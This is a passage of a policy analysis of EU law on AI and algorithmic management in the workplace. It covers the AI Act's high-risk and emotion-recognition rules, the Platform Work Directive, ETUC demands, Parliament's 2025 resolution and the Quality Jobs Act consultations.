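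The call-scoring program would almost certainly be high-risk, since it evaluates performance. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, classifies as high-risk a program that ranks staff by past behaviour and assigns their shifts, but not one that only gives employees feedback on voluntary training. According to the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier cannot avoid this classification just by requiring a person to check the results.

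If the company cut the agent's bonus because of her rating, she could probably demand an explanation. *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision with serious adverse effects and what the main elements of that decision were. But this right does not oblige the company to change the rating.

The objections to self-assessment and private standards remain. Of the stand-alone uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can require an outside check, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Standards were also late, and this regulation, part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk employment systems from August 2026 to December 2027. *The European Union's AI Act*, a critical assessment of the final law, objects that the Act leaves key regulatory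 tasks largely to providers "without adequate oversight".

The ban on emotion recognition at work, which has applied since February 2025, was a clearer success for the unions. It allows exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. The digital rights group CDT explains in *AI at Work* (2025) that safety here means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to catch thieves. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a supplier also cannot avoid the definition by saying that its product detects an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

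The program's tone score would therefore be illegal, but the company could still get around the ban in some ways. CDT criticises the Commission's guidelines for adding exceptions that the Act does not contain. The guidelines apply the ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice, so a program that analyses a written transcript of the same call may be lawful. They also let call centres track customers' emotions. A company could then judge an agent by how angry her callers sound, even though their anger may have more to do with the company's prices than with her work.

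In *Shaping a new Social Contract for AI*, the ETUC's general secretary, Esther Lynch (2024), said that the AI Act "does not deal with the world of work". That was an exaggeration, though the Act gives unions no new say over the technology. Lynch renewed the call for a directive. The 2020 resolution had left open which humans should be in control of AI, and Lynch meant workers, who should have a say over "if, when and how AI is used". The 2022 resolution had been more modest, because it left individual decisions to managers and gave workers influence mainly through their representatives.

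### What the Platform Work Directive gave workers

The Platform Work Directive of October 2024 comes much closer to the ETUC's proposal. It requires platforms to explain which data their systems use, which factors matter most and how a person's behaviour affects decisions. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. Platforms must give anyone who challenges a decision a reasoned written reply within two weeks, and must correct the decision or pay compensation if it infringed the person's rights. They cannot dismiss or discipline staff for overseeing these systems, which is almost exactly the protection the ETUC had requested for managers.

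The rules on emotions are also stricter than the AI Act's. Platforms may not use their monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data on a person's emotional or psychological state, so the ban covers analysing transcripts as well as voices. They also may not process private conversations or try to predict whether someone will join a union.

The collective rights are weaker than the ETUC wanted. Platforms must consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to introduce or substantially change these systems, and involve them in an evaluation at least every two years, but the representatives cannot veto monitoring. They can choose an expert, but the platform has to pay only if it has more than 250 workers in the country concerned, and the costs must be proportionate.

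Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies only to companies that organise paid work through a website, app or similar means at a customer's request, and that use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. This excludes an online retailer's warehouse and a bank's own contact centre. If the bank hired freelancers through an app to answer its calls, the app's operator would probably be covered, and the freelancers would have stronger individual rights against the scoring software than the bank's employees have.

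## The campaign for binding rules in the Quality Jobs Act, 2025 and 2026

The ETUC presents its latest campaign partly as a demand that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen keep her word. In its January 2026 reply to the Commission, it asked for binding legislation on AI at work, in line with a "promise" it said she had made at its Berlin congress in May 2023. Just before the congress, Esther Lynch had said she wanted a guarantee that no worker would be "subject to the will of a machine" (Cazeres, *Humans must stay in control of AI, European trade union chief warns*, 2023).

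The published text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the 15th Congress*, contains no such promise. Von der Leyen said that "no one should be fired because of an algorithm" and that "human in control" must be the underlying principle. But she said only that the Commission was "keeping a very close eye on the potential need to regulate" for workers outside digital platforms. Paulic wrote in *Commission is studying possibility of regulating use of artificial intelligence* that von der Leyen had "opened the door" to possible legislation, which is a more accurate description.

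Her 2024 instructions to Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for jobs, went a little further. The ETUC quotes them as mentioning "an initiative on algorithmic management" and "possible legislation on AI in the workplace". But an initiative can consist of guidance, so the instructions still did not commit the Commission to a binding law.

### The March 2025 resolution

The ETUC's Executive Committee renewed its call for a directive on algorithmic systems at its meeting on 4 and 5 March 2025, in the resolution *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*. By then the EU had passed the Platform Work Directive, and the ETUC called that law's chapter on algorithmic management a strong foundation for rules covering every workplace.

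It also called for workers and their representatives to have the right "to challenge and overturn" AI decisions. As in 2022, the wording did not make clear whether workers could overturn a decision themselves or would have to file a complaint to get it reversed.

The sharpest passage criticises the Commission's withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, announced on 12 February. The ETUC said that people harmed by workplace accidents, unfair dismissals or biased hiring software would find it harder to obtain redress. It also feared that workers who operate AI systems could be held liable instead of the companies that develop or choose to use them. In 2020, however, it had listed coders among those who should be liable.

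The proposal covered claims outside a contract. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a company's fault and what the system did. That could have helped a job applicant rejected by biased software, but it would have done little for a dismissed employee, who normally relies on the employment contract and dismissal law.

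The rest of the resolution goes well beyond the management of staff:

- **Data work.** People who label training data or moderate disturbing content often have low wages and close monitoring, in Europe as well as in poorer countries. The ETUC wanted the EU's law on corporate due diligence to keep companies liable for abuses in their supply chains.
- **Copyright.** Creators should give informed consent to the use of their work and receive fair pay for it, and the law should protect them from unauthorised copies of their voice or likeness.
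- **Energy.** Companies should have to report the environmental footprint of their AI and reduce its energy use.
- **Market concentration.** The ETUC asked for stricter competition law, taxes to redistribute wealth from AI, and public investment in European alternatives. It even suggested a publicly funded social media platform, on the model of public broadcasters.

The resolution's section on energy is careless. The ETUC claimed in one sentence that training large models can use as much electricity as entire countries and that one model can cause the lifetime emissions of five cars. These quantities differ greatly in scale, and the resolution gives no source for either.

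Most of these demands need separate laws, because a directive on working conditions cannot regulate copyright or competition. Even so, the ETUC later listed measures against market concentration among its demands for the Quality Jobs Act, in a statement published by industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions.

### Parliament asks for a proposal

The ETUC then sought support in the European Parliament, where the MEP Andrzej Buła was preparing a report on the subject. Deputy general secretary Isabelle Schömann asked MEPs to support the report in her letter of 13 October, *The EU needs a Dedicated Directive on Algorithmic Management and AI* (2025). She argued that a directive would make all companies compete under the same rules, and wrote that the ETUC's affiliates backed the demand unanimously, which is notable given the Nordic unions' reasons for caution.

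The European Parliament adopted its resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), on 17 December. The treaties let Parliament request a proposal from the Commission, which can refuse but has to give reasons. The request was cautious. Parliament asked the Commission to assess the effects of a law first, including on competitiveness and small firms, and then to make a proposal based on the results. The detailed recommendations apply only "if" the Commission submits a proposal.

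Those recommendations nevertheless contain much of what the ETUC wanted. Employers would have to tell workers in writing what each system does, which data it collects and how it affects their working conditions. They could not process data on emotions, private conversations or off-duty activities, or predict who might join a union. The ban also covers biometric data without exception, so it would apparently prohibit a fingerprint lock on a laboratory door. In the resolution's preamble, Parliament accepted the ETUC's long-standing argument that an employee's consent should not justify automated monitoring.

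Parliament chose to build its consultation rules on a 2002 directive, which already requires employers to consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to bring substantial changes in the organisation of work. Introducing software that directly affects pay, evaluation, tasks or working time would automatically count as such a decision, which would prevent arguments over whether a particular program is important enough. But the directive covers only companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, depending on the country, so many workers in small firms would be informed but not consulted.

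### The ETUC's reply of January 2026

The Commission had meanwhile opened its first consultation on the Quality Jobs Act on 4 December 2025. The Act would be either a law or "a package of initiatives, not all of them legislative", according to Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting*. The ETUC's Executive Committee adopted its reply to the consultation at an extraordinary meeting on 28 January 2026. The reply covers AI as well as telework, restructuring, health and safety, subcontracting and enforcement.

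On AI, the ETUC welcomed Parliament's resolution but wanted a clearer duty for companies to set up a body where workers and management discuss new systems. Its own demands were stricter than the resolution's on several points.

| Subject | European Parliament, December 2025 | ETUC, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal and discipline | A person must decide | No use of algorithmic systems for these purposes |
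| Challenging a decision | Review by a person who can override the system | Human review, and a right for workers to "check and revise" decisions |
| Assessment before use | Health and safety risks | Also working conditions, fundamental rights and equality |
| Outside experts | A subject for consultation | Employers pay for them |
| Small firms | Duties in proportion to size and resources | Impact assessment for every employer, whatever its size |

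The ETUC's demands on dismissal and discipline are hard to reconcile. It asked for a complete ban on using software for these purposes, but also for rights to challenge software-based dismissals, which the ban would already prevent. It added that the law must give at least as much protection as the Platform Work Directive, under which software may recommend a dismissal but a person decides. The directive's standard looks like the ETUC's minimum, and the complete ban looks like its opening position.

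The ETUC also wrote in the list that the human-in-command principle "has to be defined", but it did not offer a definition, even though it had been using the principle for six years. Its proposed ban on intrusive applications was no clearer. It defined these as applications that use biometric data "expressly prohibited in the workplace", so the ban would cover only what another rule already prohibits.

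An important demand from 2022, the ban on algorithmic monitoring without a collective agreement, is missing. The ETUC instead asked for stronger rights to bargaining, information and consultation, and for workers to take part in setting the rules on data. These measures are less likely than the ban to need unanimity among governments, but they would give unions less power over an employer who refuses to compromise.

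The most useful addition is probably the demand that labour inspectorates have the powers, skills and access to audit workplace systems. Inspectors could choose which systems to examine, which is far more practical than auditing every algorithm-based decision, as the ETUC had demanded in 2020. The ETUC also wanted training during paid working time and a renewed attempt at a directive on AI liability.

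Another new demand was that the Act should require companies to share the profits from AI, for example through shorter hours or higher wages. The EU could hardly order wage increases, because the treaty article on working conditions excludes pay. The ETUC also asserted that AI was already generating "significant productivity gains". Lynch was more careful in the ETUC's 2026 statement *Europe must shape AI before it reshapes Europe’s jobs*, saying that technology "alone does not increase productivity" and that companies must also invest in skills and in how they organise work.

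The Commission also asked whether the social partners would consider negotiating with each other. The ETUC answered that "the necessary conditions" did not exist. It gave no reasons in that answer, but elsewhere in the reply it cited the failed telework talks.

### How common the systems are, and what they do to workers

A new law on ordinary workplaces needs evidence from those workplaces, but the ETUC's four most detailed cases come from public administration. In 2020 a British algorithm lowered many pupils' exam grades because it relied heavily on their schools' past results. Risk profiling led the Dutch tax authority to wrongly accuse around 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. French tax officials used AI to find undeclared swimming pools on satellite images, largely without involving professional surveyors. In Serbia, thousands of people lost welfare benefits under an automated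 system whose data social workers could not correct.

The ETUC called the parallels with work "structurally similar". The cases show what can happen when teachers or social workers cannot overrule a program, which is relevant to the demand that human decision-makers have real authority. But the software assessed pupils, parents, taxpayers and benefit claimants, and none of the four cases shows an employer using software to manage its staff.

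Some of the ETUC's figures are also unreliable. It cited a special Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey, as showing that 62 per cent of workers know their employer uses digital technology to manage them. The European Parliament's resolution, apparently drawing on the same survey, gives 62 per cent as the share of Europeans with a positive view of robots and AI at work, and reports that fewer than half of those in work said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies. The ETUC seems to have matched the number to the wrong question. Its more important figures, that only 18 per cent had received a detailed explanation and that 77 per cent of Europeans wanted workers involved in designing and adapting the technology, agree with Parliament's.

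The ETUC also pointed out that about one in five EU companies with at least ten employees use AI, and concluded that software increasingly assigns and supervises work. The conclusion doesn't follow from that figure, because a company may use AI without using it to manage anyone. The most common use in 2025 was analysing written language, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

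Parliament cited better evidence from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, in which 26.5 per cent of workers said a computer program monitored their performance and 27.4 per cent said they received tasks from a computer system. Estimates of the share of companies that use some form of algorithmic management range from 25 to 80 per cent, mostly because they define it differently.

A Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026 provides more recent figures for small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger ones. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of them use AI or algorithmic management. Of these, 36 per cent use it to monitor performance and productivity (about 15 per cent of all companies surveyed), and 30 per cent use it for logistics, planning and scheduling. Most described their use as limited and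 experimental, and only 2 per cent reported fully automated decisions.

That last figure means that a ban on fully automated decisions would change very little, although employers could also quote it as proof that people are already in control. A manager makes the final decision for most workers affected by such software, perhaps after only a glance at a score, so any useful law has to cover the software's recommendations too.

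Aloisi and De Stefano report that a Eurofound study links algorithmic performance monitoring with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) describes workers' experiences with digital tools as largely positive, but notes that monitoring and management technologies can increase stress. These findings fit the ETUC's argument much better than the four cases do. But they do not prove that software causes the strain, since companies that already push their staff hard may also be more likely to monitor them.

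Parliament cited an OECD survey in which 60 per cent of managers thought algorithmic management improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had some concern about the tools they used. More than a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and a similar share could not follow the system's logic.

### Whether existing law is enough

BusinessEurope and the ETUC published their replies to the first consultation within days of each other and disagreed on the need for new legislation, which Agence Europe's *Quality jobs* called unsurprising. According to *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (Pape, 2026), BusinessEurope argues that jobs in Europe are generally good, and much better than in other regions. It sees the main problems as an ageing workforce, the many people outside the labour market and a skills mismatch,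 and warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine talks between unions and employers. The small-business body SMEunited titled one of its contributions *Quality Jobs Roadmap: put Think Small First into action*, according to a list by the European Economic and Social Committee. "Think Small First" is the EU principle that lawmakers should consider small companies from the start.

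Employers could also cite the Commission, which called the AI Act and the GDPR a "comprehensive framework" for digital technology at work in its first consultation document. The AI Act's main duties for employers do not apply yet, so it is reasonable to ask why the EU should add another law before anyone knows how this one works. The ETUC used much the same reasoning against the Digital Omnibus, when it said the EU should implement and evaluate the AI Act and the GDPR before changing them.

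The ETUC replies that better enforcement cannot supply rights that a law does not contain. The AI Act gives unions no say over which software an employer introduces, and it does not cover simple programs without AI. Aloisi and De Stefano similarly argue that an employer can handle personal data lawfully under the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. Pape, who takes no side, also finds the AI Act's duties for employers limited, and notes that the GDPR does not make clear when employers may monitor their staff.

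This is convincing, although the ETUC exaggerated when it wrote that workers' protection from AI is "not enforceable at all". It also argued that introducing such a system counts as a substantial change under the 2002 directive on consultation. If so, larger employers must already consult their staff, and part of the new law would only confirm that duty. This would still be worthwhile, because workers' representatives would no longer have to prove in each case that the directive applies.

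Employers have a better case on small firms. Under the ETUC's proposal, a café with six employees and shift-planning software would have to carry out an impact assessment covering fundamental rights, involve a union in it, and repeat it regularly. Parliament's approach, with duties that depend on the employer's size and the level of risk, makes more sense.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission weakened its own argument about existing law in November 2025, when its Digital Omnibus proposed to relax parts of that law. The ETUC objected that the package would make it easier for employers to claim a "legitimate interest" in using employees' data, and would loosen the rules on sensitive data in AI training. The package would also widen the GDPR's exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, because a decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made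 it. This change is significant for employees because a contract governs their whole working life.

Another objection was that the Commission wanted to drop a registration requirement from the AI Act. A supplier can argue that its product is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed use, such as recruitment. The Act required suppliers to register these products, which let outsiders see who had claimed the exemption.

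When Parliament voted on the AI part of the package, the ETUC acknowledged that MEPs had kept the duty to promote staff's understanding of AI, but said other amendments weakened protections for workers' safety. Schömann argued in the statement, published by industriAll Europe, that this made a separate law on AI at work even more necessary. The EU's 2026 decision to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk employment systems somewhat strengthens that argument, because workers will wait longer even for the limited protections that employers consider sufficient.

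### The second consultation and the wait for a proposal

The Commission opened its second consultation on 20 July 2026. On AI, it wanted to make automated decisions more transparent and human-centred and to protect employees from excessive monitoring, according to its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The social partners had until 28 September to reply.

The ETUC thought that the consultation covered the right issues, but complained that the Commission often listed non-binding measures as options. In the ETUC's response, published by industriAll Europe, Lynch said that promising to enforce existing rules or raise awareness "just does not cut it". The Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. If it proposed a single directive, opponents of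 the rules on subcontracting might hold up the rules on AI too.

For many union members, the Act is mainly about issues other than AI. On 1 December, 800 workers from construction, transport, food and hospitality rallied outside the Commission's headquarters, with subcontracting as the main subject. They delivered their demands in a giant gift box, according to EFBWW, the federation of building and wood workers. The headline demands were limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and stronger inspections, and none mentioned AI.

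Aloisi and De Stefano reported that Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the Act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. On 3 December the Commission was still preparing to present it that month, according to Avanti's *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità* (2026). Some unionists expected little from the Act. Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, feared that the political climate would water down the rules, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

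Even a strong proposal would take years to reach workplaces, because Parliament and the national governments would have to agree on it and each country would then have to change its own law. The whole process took five years for the Platform Work Directive.
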